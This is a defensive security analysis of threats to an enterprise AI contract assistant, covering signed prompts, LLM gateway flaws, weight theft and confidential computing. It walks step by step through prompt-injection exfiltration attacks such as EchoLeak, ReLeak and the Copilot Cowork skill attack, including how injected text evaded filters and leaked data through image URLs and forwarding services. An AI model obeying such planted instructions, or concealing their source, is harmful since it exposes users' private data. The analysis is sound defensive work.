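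The guarantee also depends on the checkpoints running correctly, and by default they run in the same process as the agent. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that an attacker cannot tamper with the agent framework itself and treat such attacks as out of scope, but the attackers who uploaded altered releases of Microsoft's agent-framework did tamper with one. Such malicious code could disable a checkpoint in its own process, although a checkpoint on another machine would still apply its policy. The company would therefore do better to run checkpoints separately from the agent, but would still need the controls on packages.

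### What is in use

NVIDIA signs the skills in its public catalogue, in what it describes as a public experiment. It scans and reviews each skill before signing the finished folder, so users can use the signature to check that they received what NVIDIA reviewed. NVIDIA's documentation recommends a strict check that fails if the folder contains an unsigned file, but the sample commands in its announcement make the verifier ignore such files. A user who copied those commands would not detect a malicious setup guide added to a signed skill.

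Support within MCP is less advanced. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed five open proposals for new labels on tools and related features, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for marking trust and sensitivity. *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026), from MCP Hangar, a project that intercepts MCP traffic, describes another proposal, still open on 1 May, that would require servers to publish a digest for every tool. MCP Hangar had already built the core of this proposal into its own software, so a company can pin digests before the standard requires servers to publish them.

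MCPS is still one person's proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. The August version, Sharif's *MCPS* (2026), expires in February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Rajagopalan and Rao have built authenticated-workflow adapters for nine agent frameworks, including MCP and LangChain, but they leave their experience with large deployments to a companion paper.

The company can keep its prompt templates, approved tool definitions and skills in its existing code repository, require a second person to approve changes, and have the build job sign them in a single manifest. The server would then refuse to start if a prompt had been edited after signing. When tool definitions arrive from outside servers while the assistant is running, the application itself has to compare them with the approved versions each time it fetches the list.

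## How data leaves through a model's answers and tool calls

Even if every model file, prompt and tool definition is the approved version, the assistant can still send a contract to a stranger, because it reads text that strangers wrote. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way:

1. The system can read private data.
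2. It also reads untrusted text, meaning anything an attacker could have written or changed.
3. It can send data to a place where the attacker can read it.

The assistant meets all three conditions because it reads contracts, suppliers wrote parts of them, and it has an e-mail tool and a web tool. A single tool can meet two conditions. The web tool brings in pages that anybody could have written, and each request sends an outside server an address that can contain a sentence from a contract.

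### EchoLeak, from incoming e-mail to outgoing request

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, now Cato AI Labs, found that they could extract data from it by sending an employee one e-mail. They named the attack EchoLeak. It is a zero-click attack, which means that the victim does not have to open the message or click on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the data moved:

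1. The attacker sends a long e-mail. Its instructions seem to address the human recipient and never mention an AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected text lets it through.
2. The e-mail repeats these instructions under headings on different office topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence. A question about any of them is likely to make Copilot retrieve the e-mail.
3. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot puts the e-mail and the company's internal documents into the same model input.
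4. The model follows the instructions. It picks the most sensitive item in its input and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
5. Copilot removes links to outside sites from answers, but its filter recognises only the usual notation. It misses a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. The page has a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server is not on it. The image address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams service that is on the list and fetches any address it receives.
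7. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, which records the address and the secret in it.

The employee sees an ordinary answer, at worst with a broken image. The e-mail also contains an instruction never to mention the e-mail, so Copilot does not cite it.

Three controls in Copilot failed. The input filter checked for text that addresses an AI, the link filter checked for only one way of writing a link, and the list of permitted sites included a service that forwards requests. The link filter would have been the easiest to get right, because the program that displays the answer has to recognise every link notation anyway. Removing outside images at that point would have worked for any notation.

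Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world zero-click exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the exploit worked on a real product, since the only known attacks were the researchers' own. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, in which an e-mail got Copilot to hide inbox data in a link, but the user still had to click it.

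### ReLeak in 2026

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each begins with an unread e-mail that Copilot retrieves while answering a legitimate request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, but the block failed.

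Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that in the image attack, the browser passed the data to the attacker through Bing. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. This suggests that Microsoft closed the Teams route without checking whether every other service on the list could forward data.

Microsoft patched the flaws behind the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real victims. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in saying this, but finding three new ways to extract data from a product that Microsoft had already repaired is fair evidence for the claim.

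### The output channels

Tao and colleagues, whose study of custom GPTs appeared in the threat model, list five channels through which data enters and leaves: conversation, files, the network, commands and logins to other services. Knowing what triggers an outgoing request also helps in planning defences, because a check on tool calls can't stop a request that the employee's browser makes.

The browser requests images in an answer when it displays the answer, so no one has to click. Links usually need a click, but the user may not see what a link contains. The 2024 Copilot attack encoded the stolen data in invisible characters. *SearchLeak* (Taler, June 2026) described another attack on Copilot in which one click was enough to expose e-mails, files and one-time login codes.

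With web requests, the tool itself contacts the outside server, and the data can leave in the address or in a search query. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes an attack on the workplace software Notion from September 2025. Instructions in white text on a white PDF page got Notion's agent to put a client list into a web address and pass it to the search tool, which accepted addresses as well as search terms. Switching off web search may not prevent such leaks. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Atlassian's assistant leaked project tickets and internal documents despite an organisation's restrictions on web search.

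A hosted agent can make the request that leaks the data from its provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that might leave no trace in the user's browser or the company's own monitoring.

E-mail and chat messages can carry data in their text or attachments. Even a message that an agent sends to its own user can leak data, as PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed in May 2026. Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that works with a user's files and messages. Five malicious lines in an 81-line skill file got it to send the user a Teams message with hidden images. The image addresses contained download links that open a file without a login. When the user read the message, Teams requested the images and so sent the links to the attacker. The attack worked in all five trials.

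An agent that writes software can leak a secret by committing it to a code repository that outsiders can read, or by running a program that sends it to an outside server. If a supplier can open a document that the agent edits, every edit can also carry data to that supplier. A sharing link can expose a file of any size in a few dozen characters, so limiting the length of outgoing messages would not prevent the theft.

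### Blocking images and links

The defences act at different points between the incoming text and the outside server:

```
Contract, e-mail or web page
    |
    |   filter for injected text
    v
  Model
    |
    |--> answer ---> block on images and links ---> employee's browser
    |
    '--> tool call ---> confirmation ---> permitted destinations ---> tool
```

The assistant's answers are about contracts and rules, so the display code can drop all outside images without losing anything the answers need. Employees need links to the source passages, but the application can build those from the document store's records rather than use addresses the model wrote. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links at all.

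This closes the channel that EchoLeak used. Data can still leave through the e-mail and web tools, which do not depend on the display. Images in e-mails also remain a problem because the recipient's mail program displays them, so the e-mail tool should send only plain text.

### Restricting destinations

A list of permitted destinations, like the one for e-mail recipients in the threat model, can also apply to images and web requests. However, attackers have repeatedly found a destination on the list that they could use to extract data. Apart from EchoLeak, the cases in the table come from Willison's notes.

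| Product | Permitted destination | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | A Microsoft Teams service | It forwarded requests to any address |
| Salesforce Agentforce (2025) | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered it themselves |
| Google Antigravity (2025) | A public site that records incoming requests | Anyone could create a page there and read what arrived |
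| Claude Cowork (2026) | Anthropic's own interface for developers | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's account |

A name on the list is therefore weak evidence of who will receive the data. Before adding a destination, the company's engineers should check whether it forwards requests or lets outsiders store files, and they should recheck who owns it. For Anthropic's API, they would also have to restrict requests to the company's own account, since the attacker and the victim used the same address with different keys.

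The application can go further and restrict the whole address. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so the model could not invent one that contained private data. In July 2026, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a gap in this rule, because the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with one link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The site also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

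The same rule would suit the assistant's web tool, but a little data can still leave through which page the assistant opens. If a search returns ten pages and the attacker controls all of them, each visit reveals at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. This is equivalent to one decimal digit, so a ten-digit account number would take ten visits. Limiting page visits per question makes this slow. The search provider still sees the search terms, which may contain contract text.

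If a model can e-mail only addresses in the staff directory, the main remaining gap is any exception to that rule. For example, if suppliers are added because staff need to write to them, a planted instruction can make the model send one supplier's prices to another. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues more generally that wherever a system permits e-mail, an injected prompt can still make it send data in a plausible message.

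### Asking for confirmation

The application can also ask the employee to approve each tool call before it runs. This works only if people read what they approve. Willison cites an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Each session included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. Auto mode, in which software decides what to allow, would have blocked 89 percent of these commands, though Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product. Developers who approve dozens of commands may also be less careful than an employee who sends two e-mails a day. Even so, the low refusal rate is a strong reason not to rely on approval alone.

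Exceptions weaken approval prompts further. Microsoft's documentation said that Copilot Cowork asks before it sends a message, but Cowork did not ask when the recipient was the user. PromptArmor also found that the interface never showed the message's malicious content, even when the user expanded the list of completed actions.

The assistant should ask for approval only when an e-mail goes to someone new or outside the company, so that requests stay rare. The application should generate the approval screen without using the model, and the screen should show the real address, the full text and any attachment. Data can still leave through an image or link in an answer, because displaying an answer is not a tool call and doesn't trigger an approval request.

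### Filters that detect injected text

A filter checks contracts, e-mails and web pages for injected instructions before the model reads them. EchoLeak got past one because its instructions looked like ordinary office correspondence. Ravia notes that training a good filter takes many real examples of injected text, which are scarce. Reddy and Gujral believe that strictly separating outside text, for example with markers, could have blocked EchoLeak, but models do not always follow them.

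Newer systems do much better in tests. In one test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation and doubts that any such check can catch a malicious package that looks like a normal part of a project's set-up.

A filter is worth having for the assistant because it stops crude attacks and takes little effort. But it doesn't close any of the channels through which data can leave, so if one planted instruction gets past it, the attacker can use every channel that the other defences have left open.

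### Removing one of the three conditions

Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the conditions for data theft, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing requests. OpenAI says injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Some functions also stop working, so OpenAI describes the mode as a trade-off for people at higher risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

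The company cannot remove untrusted text from the assistant's contract work, because suppliers wrote the contracts, but it can split the assistant into two modes. A research mode would have the web tool but no access to contracts. A contract mode would have no web tool and could only draft e-mails for employees to send. The two modes must not share a memory. Paul's attack on Claude worked because the model could recall earlier conversations while it was reading a hostile website.

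In contract mode, the only remaining way for data to leave is through the employee, who may send the list by hand to a fake finance-team address that the assistant found in a document. A drawback of the split is that nobody can ask the assistant to compare a contract price with prices on the web.

### Information-flow control and CaMeL

Information-flow control can block the theft while keeping all three conditions. The system labels each piece of data with its source and blocks it from going anywhere it isn't allowed. The best-known version for language models is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text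 but has no tools.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to list the contracts that end this year and mail the list to the finance team. The planning model might write this program:

```
contracts = find_contracts("ends this year")
summary   = quarantined_model("List each supplier and end date", contracts)
address   = staff_directory("finance team")
send_email(address, summary)
```

The planning model never reads a contract, so an instruction planted in one cannot add a step to the program. The quarantined model may read the instruction and even follow it, but it can only return text, which the program stores as `summary`.

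Separating the models is not enough if the program takes the recipient's address from a document. An attacker could then change the address without changing the program. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches two labels to every value: its sources, and the people who may read it. When the program combines values a and b, the labels combine as well:

```
sources(result) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)
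readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)
```

The result keeps the sources of both values, and only people who may read both may read it. For example, supplier A may read its own contract, and so may supplier B:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with A | A, document store | Staff, A |
| Contract with B | B, document store | Staff, B |
| Comparison of the two | A, B, document store | Staff |

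Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A sensible policy for the e-mail tool would require that every recipient be allowed to read the text. The assistant could then answer a supplier's question about its own contract but not send that supplier the comparison. A plain list of approved recipients would allow both e-mails, because both suppliers would be on it.

### CaMeL's guarantee and its cost

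CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change which steps the program contains, and that tool calls cannot pass labelled data to readers the policy excludes. The guarantee holds even if neither model recognises an attack, provided that the interpreter and labels are correct and the policy covers the harm in question. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance.

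Debenedetti and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 percent for an agent without it, or about one-twelfth fewer. That is a small loss to accept for a system that handles contracts, but how much it matters to a particular company depends on what its employees ask for.

The design handles some requests badly. If an employee writes "follow the renewal steps in this contract", the planning model cannot plan the steps because it cannot see them. Labels can also be too strict. The sentence "two contracts end in March" reveals almost nothing, but it carries the labels of every contract it draws on, so the policy would stop the assistant from sending it to a supplier. The employee would have to approve an exception, and frequent exceptions bring back the problem of people approving everything.

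*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. This is plausible for plans that fail because of programming mistakes, but better models would not help with labels that are too strict.

### What CaMeL leaves open

Like signed workflows, CaMeL does not prevent planted text from making a summary false, because the labels are still correct and the e-mail still goes to the right people. CaMeL also treats the user's entire request as trusted, so an employee who pastes a supplier's e-mail into the question gives the planning model untrusted text.

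The same weakness appears when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows how the planning model of an e-mail agent can read an injected instruction directly and then send private information to the attacker. A company that gives each agent its own copy of CaMeL therefore also needs labels that stay attached to text when one agent passes it to another.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python because an error can change which steps of a program run, which makes it hard to prove that no information escapes. Suppose a program reads a contract and then visits a supplier's website, but stops with an error before the visit if the contract is worth more than a million euros. The supplier can learn something about the value from whether the visit took place, even though no labelled text left the company. The paper favours a language designed for such proofs. *CaMeLoT*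 keeps the basic design and adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that a program can check a plan before it runs.

Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system of authenticated workflows, a missing policy adds no restrictions. The company should instead refuse by default any tool that has no policy. Otherwise, an engineer who connects a new tool may create a new way for data to leave without noticing.

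The most practical gap for the assistant is that CaMeL checks who receives an e-mail but doesn't control how the recipient's software displays it. The finance team may read the contract list, so the policy permits the e-mail. But if a planted instruction has got the quarantined model to add an image with contract data in its web address, the finance team's mail program could send that data to the attacker when somebody opens the message. The company still has to send e-mails as plain text and keep outside images out of the assistant's answers.

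## Theft of keys, logs and model weights from the serving infrastructure

CaMeL and the other controls on answers and tool calls cover only data that the model handles. An intruder on the gateway, the log server or the machine that runs the model can copy keys, prompts and weights without going through the model.

### Gateways with a default key or none

A gateway holds the keys for every provider it uses, so one break-in can expose them all. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that the security firm Wiz tested 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6 percent accepted a default administrator key or asked for none. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), Wiz found the servers in February 2026 through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Of the 294 that let Wiz in, 191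 had no key set and 103 still used the example key from LiteLLM's setup guide.

An administrator of such a gateway can read the stored provider keys and every prompt and reply that passes through it. Setting the master key also turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway started without a master key gave every request full administrator rights.

The 9.6 percent applies only to gateways exposed to the internet, some of which may have been honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Wiz searched again in August and found more than 85,000 servers, but most appeared to be test systems or honeypots. The two counts are therefore not comparable, and there is no current figure. The company can check its own gateway in a minute by trying the example key.

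### Flaws in the gateway software

A strong key does not help if the software fails to check it. Wiz used an AI coding agent to search LiteLLM's source code and found such a failure in the part that connects to MCP tools. The gateway passes on tokens that are not valid LiteLLM keys because they may be meant for an outside service such as GitHub, but the faulty code let a request through even if its token was meaningless. An attacker could then use any tool that the operator had opened to all users. Shriki reports that attackers have exploited this flaw on Wiz's honeypots.

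Two other groups found ways for an ordinary user to take over the gateway. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, describes two flaws, found by the security firm Check Point, that any account holder could exploit. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* combines three further flaws to turn a default low-privilege user into an administrator who can run code on the server. The table covers Wiz's and Check Point's findings.

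| Weakness | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker gains | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless token accepted (CVE-2026-59822) | A connection to the gateway | Tools open to all users | Yes |
| Missing permission check (CVE-2026-35029) | Any account | Control of the gateway | Yes |
| Redirected requests (CVE-2026-59823) | Any account | Provider keys | Yes |
| Custom checks that run as code (CVE-2026-59821) | Administrator rights | Full control of the gateway's container | Yes |
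| Routes to any address | Administrator rights | The server's cloud credentials | No |

A LiteLLM administrator can create a route that forwards requests to any address, including the internal one from which a cloud server fetches its own credentials. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this outside a test. LiteLLM's maintainers have not changed this behaviour because they treat administrators as trusted.

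Wiz and LiteLLM also disagree about how serious the flaw in custom checks is. Wiz stresses that it gives an attacker complete control of the container, while LiteLLM rates it at 2.1 out of 10 because only an administrator can use it. The low rating is reasonable for a gateway with a strong key, but not for the 294 servers in Wiz's scan, where anyone could get administrator access.

An intruder on the gateway can also tamper with a model's replies. Obsidian Security demonstrated this by inserting tool calls into the replies that a coding agent received. In the company's assistant, an intruder could add a tool call that sends an e-mail to a hosted model's reply, but the list of approved recipients would still block an outside address.

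### How attackers emptied a gateway

Microsoft (2026) investigated a real attack on a LiteLLM gateway and reconstructed the main steps:

1. The attackers probably got in through known flaws in a gateway exposed to the internet. They could then run commands as the gateway program.
2. They read the program's environment variables, which are settings that it receives when it starts. These contained provider keys, the master key and the login for the gateway's database.
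3. They used the database login to copy model settings and the virtual keys that the gateway issues to its own users.
4. They sent the data to their own servers, with two other programs as fallbacks if the first one failed.
5. They installed software to mine cryptocurrency and left themselves a way back in.

In a second case, attackers altered RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with a language model, so that it copied every new provider key as someone entered it. Victims had to clean the server before replacing their keys, as with the October LiteLLM release.

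Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a separate secret store instead of environment variables. This would have made the second step less productive, but the gateway must still fetch the keys to use them. In Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, attackers read a gateway's master key from the memory of the running program. A secret store therefore mainly helps the company see who fetched a key and replace it quickly.

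Limiting what each key can do reduces the damage from theft even when the thief exploits no flaw in the gateway, as with the malicious LiteLLM packages. If each team has its own virtual key with a spending limit, a thief who steals one can't spend more than that limit. Provider keys also need limits set at the provider, because a thief can use them without going through the gateway.

There is an organised market for stolen access to AI services. Techzine describes a campaign in which one group scanned for exposed services, a second tested them, and a marketplace called silver.inc resold access to more than 30 providers at a discount.

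### Secrets in logs and traces

Companies often protect logs less carefully than the systems that produce them. LiteLLM lets operators add guardrails, which check requests or answers, and logs what each guardrail returns. On 18 March 2026, LiteLLM reported that if a guardrail returned the whole request, the log could include the request's headers, with API keys in plain text.

The keys could then appear in the spending logs that administrators see and in traces, detailed records of how a request moves through a system. Anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could read the traces. The gateway kept working normally, and LiteLLM does not know how long the leak had existed. Version 1.82.3 removes the headers before logging, but it cannot delete copies already in other systems. Affected companies had to search their old logs and replace any exposed keys.

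Braintrust's software for monitoring AI applications similarly recorded the credentials that applications passed to LiteLLM. The corrected version records only fields on a list known to be safe. This is more reliable than removing fields known to hold secrets, because a developer can pass a key under a name the filter doesn't cover. For the same reason, Braintrust warns that searching old traces can miss some keys.

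Prompts in logs are harder to deal with, because the company needs some record of what the assistant did. Logs that keep every prompt in full gradually become a second document store without the permissions of the first. An employee who isn't allowed to open a contract could read its clauses in a trace.

The assistant could instead log the employee, the time, the documents retrieved, and each tool call with its recipient. It could also store an HMAC of the prompt, so that the company could later check whether the model had received a particular text. A plain hash would be less private, because someone could hash likely questions until one matched. Engineers who need full prompts to investigate a fault could turn on full logging for a few hours and delete those logs afterwards.

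### Flaws in the inference server

An inference server is the program that loads the weights and computes the answers. SGLang and vLLM are two widely used open-source examples. Users' text reaches this program unencrypted, so a flaw in it can expose every request on the machine.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on the company, which sells private access to models. On 8 November, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its inference servers and could have watched requests as the server processed them. The intruder then reached other systems from that server and downloaded account details of about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had read stored conversations from its discontinued chat service, but it published these findings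 only one day after the attack.

A flaw in vLLM shows how an apparently minor leak can help an attacker. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses so that attackers can't predict them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an invalid image made vLLM return an error message containing one of these addresses, which reduced the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could combine this leak with a second flaw, in an image decoder, to run code on the server. Version 0.14.1 fixed the problem. The company's assistant reads only text, so its engineers could also switch off image input.

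Data can leak between customers even without an attacker. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, reports that 155 answers from a model hosted by Cloudflare contained text from other customers' requests. The leak was possible from 27 August to 9 September 2026. The affected prompts were all longer than 681,280 tokens, the capacity of the server's key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the text being processed. The model accepted up to 1,048,576 tokens. Cloudflare knew about the difference but expected SGLang, the serving software, to reject prompts that did not fit in the cache.

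Inference servers usually save time by overwriting old data in their cache instead of erasing it, so data from earlier requests can stay in memory. Cloudflare's tests had checked only status codes. A better test would put marked text in one customer's request and search for it in another customer's answers.

The company cannot inspect a provider's servers, but it can decide which contracts to send to outside models. The company's own inference server should accept connections only from the application and hold no provider keys. It also needs no internet access, since it gets its weights from the company's model store.

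### Who could steal model weights

Weight theft threatens the outside providers' models rather than the assistant's local model, whose weights are public. A thief with the weights can run the model without paying, remove its safeguards by further training, and keep using it after the developer finds the breach.

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a study of this threat for RAND, a US research organisation. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was a co-author, counts 38 distinct routes of attack. The study rates how feasible each route is for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. It then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

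| Level | Attacks that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Attacks by organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL5 takes years to prepare, because a developer has to plan its buildings and order suitable hardware long before a model needs them.

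There is little public evidence of which security level the leading laboratories have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that laboratories do not state their level publicly. The speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This is one person's impression and may be out of date.

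AI laboratories describe their own security on scales other than RAND's. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections for its weights, aimed at criminals and most other non-state attackers but not at the most capable states. These protections sound closest to RAND's SL3, but Anthropic did not claim a RAND rating, and the 2025 announcement cannot show how secure its systems are in late 2026.

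### Limits on outgoing traffic

Anthropic's new protections included a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit makes use of the fact that weights are very large:

```
time = size / rate             1 TB = 8 × 10¹² bits

at 1 Gbit/s:   8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds        about 2.2 hours
at 1 Mbit/s:   8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds    about 93 days
```

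An intruder could steal a 1-terabyte model overnight at the higher rate. At the lower one, the defenders would have three months to notice. The thief can shorten this by making the file smaller or by using several connections at once. If c is the share of the file that remains after compression and n is the number of connections, each with its own limit, the formula becomes

```
time = c × size / (n × rate)
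```

Lossless compression shrinks trained weights only moderately because many of their bits look random. Quantising the weights from 16 to 4 bits reduces the file to about a quarter of its size but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

| Method | Time for 1 TB at 1 Mbit/s per connection |
|---|---|
| One connection | 93 days |
| One connection, weights quantised first | 23 days |
| 50 connections | 44 hours |
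| 50 connections, weights quantised first | 11 hours |

The limit must therefore apply to the total traffic leaving the protected systems, not to each connection or server. It must also be high enough to carry the model's answers. Suppose a provider serves 10,000 users at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token. Their answers take up 16 Mbit/s. A thief who could use all of that bandwidth would need less than six days to copy out 1 terabyte, although users would probably notice that their answers had stopped.

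No practical limit on outbound bandwidth prevents the theft of smaller secrets. At 1 Mbit/s, a 50-byte key can be sent in less than a millisecond. If a company had fine-tuned a public model on its contracts and stored the changes as a separate 100-megabyte file, a thief could copy that file in about 13 minutes and add it to the public weights.

To protect keys and contracts, the company has to control where data goes. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to the model providers and other services that the gateway needs. In the attack on the LiteLLM gateway, such a rule at the network level would have applied to all three of the attackers' transfer programs. A thief who has an account with a permitted provider can still send data there, as the attack on Claude Cowork showed.

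Name lookups need their own control because they can carry stolen data out even if the firewall blocks the connection that would follow. Before a server connects to a site, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system. An attacker can put stolen data into the name being looked up, and the lookup may reach the attacker's name server. If one lookup carries 150 bytes, an attacker could steal a key with a single lookup but would need almost 7 billion to steal 1 terabyte. The company can have its gateway look up only approved names and send an alert for any others.

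### Confidential computing

Encrypting weights on disk protects them from somebody who steals the disk. But the server has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor creates an isolated environment, often called an enclave, and encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that does not leave the chip. Other software on the machine, including the cloud operator's, can read only the encrypted form.

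The owner of the weights also needs to know what is running inside before handing over the decryption key. This takes four steps:

1. A key server, which the owner controls, sends the enclave a random number.
2. The processor computes a digest of the code in the enclave. It signs the digest, the random number and a public key belonging to the enclave. This signed statement is called a hardware attestation.
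3. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the digest matches approved code.
4. If all three checks succeed, the key server encrypts the decryption key for that enclave and sends it. The enclave can now decrypt the weights.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation. If somebody has altered the inference server, its digest will not match and the weights will stay encrypted. A graphics processor that runs the model needs similar protection and its own attestation, or the weights will be exposed as soon as they reach it.

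The company could protect its prompts on a rented server in the same way, by sending contracts only after checking the attestation. But the attestation does not show that the approved code is free of flaws. Although the server in the NEAR AI attack ran requests in confidential mode, the intruder could still have read them because the flaw let the intruder run code inside the protected environment. The attestation would presumably have looked correct, since NEAR AI had chosen to run the vulnerable version of SGLang. Once a flaw is known, the key server must stop accepting the old digest to prevent a rollback attack.

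Researchers have also broken the hardware protection itself. In 2024, the BadRAM attack bypassed the memory protection of AMD processors using memory modules that reported a false size. AMD responded with a firmware update. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could be used to extract the key with which an Intel processor signs attestations. With that key, the researchers could produce valid attestations for code that was not running in an enclave.

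The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks. This is a serious gap for a company that rents its servers, because the cloud operator's staff have physical access. Confidential computing still makes theft harder for a remote administrator, and for an intruder who has taken over the rest of the machine but not the enclave.

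### Copying a model's abilities without its weights

A competitor can learn a lot from a developer's know-how, such as a better training method, without stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 routes by which such knowledge could leak and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but RAND points out that know-how is also in documents, code and people's heads. Limiting bandwidth doesn't stop somebody from passing it on in a short conversation.

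The competitor can also use distillation, sending a model many questions and training its own model on the answers. The imitation has different weights and may be much weaker on subjects the questions did not cover, but the competitor does not need to break into anything. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text, or 0.4 percent of the size of a 1-terabyte model, and the provider's servers send them out as normal traffic.

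Encrypted memory and signed files don't prevent a competitor from querying a model and training a copy on its answers. Providers can limit requests per account and look for accounts whose questions resemble a training set, but the competitor can spread its questions over many accounts or use stolen gateway keys.

Providers can also withhold the model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training an imitation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Xint found a gap in this protection at OpenAI. A flaw in compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it, let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. This could have made distillation cheaper even though the weights never left OpenAI's servers.

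## Red-team tests of the defences against tampering

The threat model for the assistant pairs each threat with a test, but most of the tests are described in a single line, such as "change one byte in each file in turn". A red team has to turn each description into an experiment it can run safely and repeat. Otherwise the company may learn only during an attack that somebody switched off a signature check months ago to get a server running.

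### Planning a trial

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an operation by its system, the actor the team imitates, the techniques used, the weakness they exploit, and the impact. It recommends choosing the impact first and working backwards to the routes that could produce it. For the assistant, the impact might be that employees get answers from a model nobody approved. The routes include the model hub, the company disk and the build system's upload token.

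The check should stop unapproved changes whether they come from an attacker or from an engineer correcting a prompt directly on the server.

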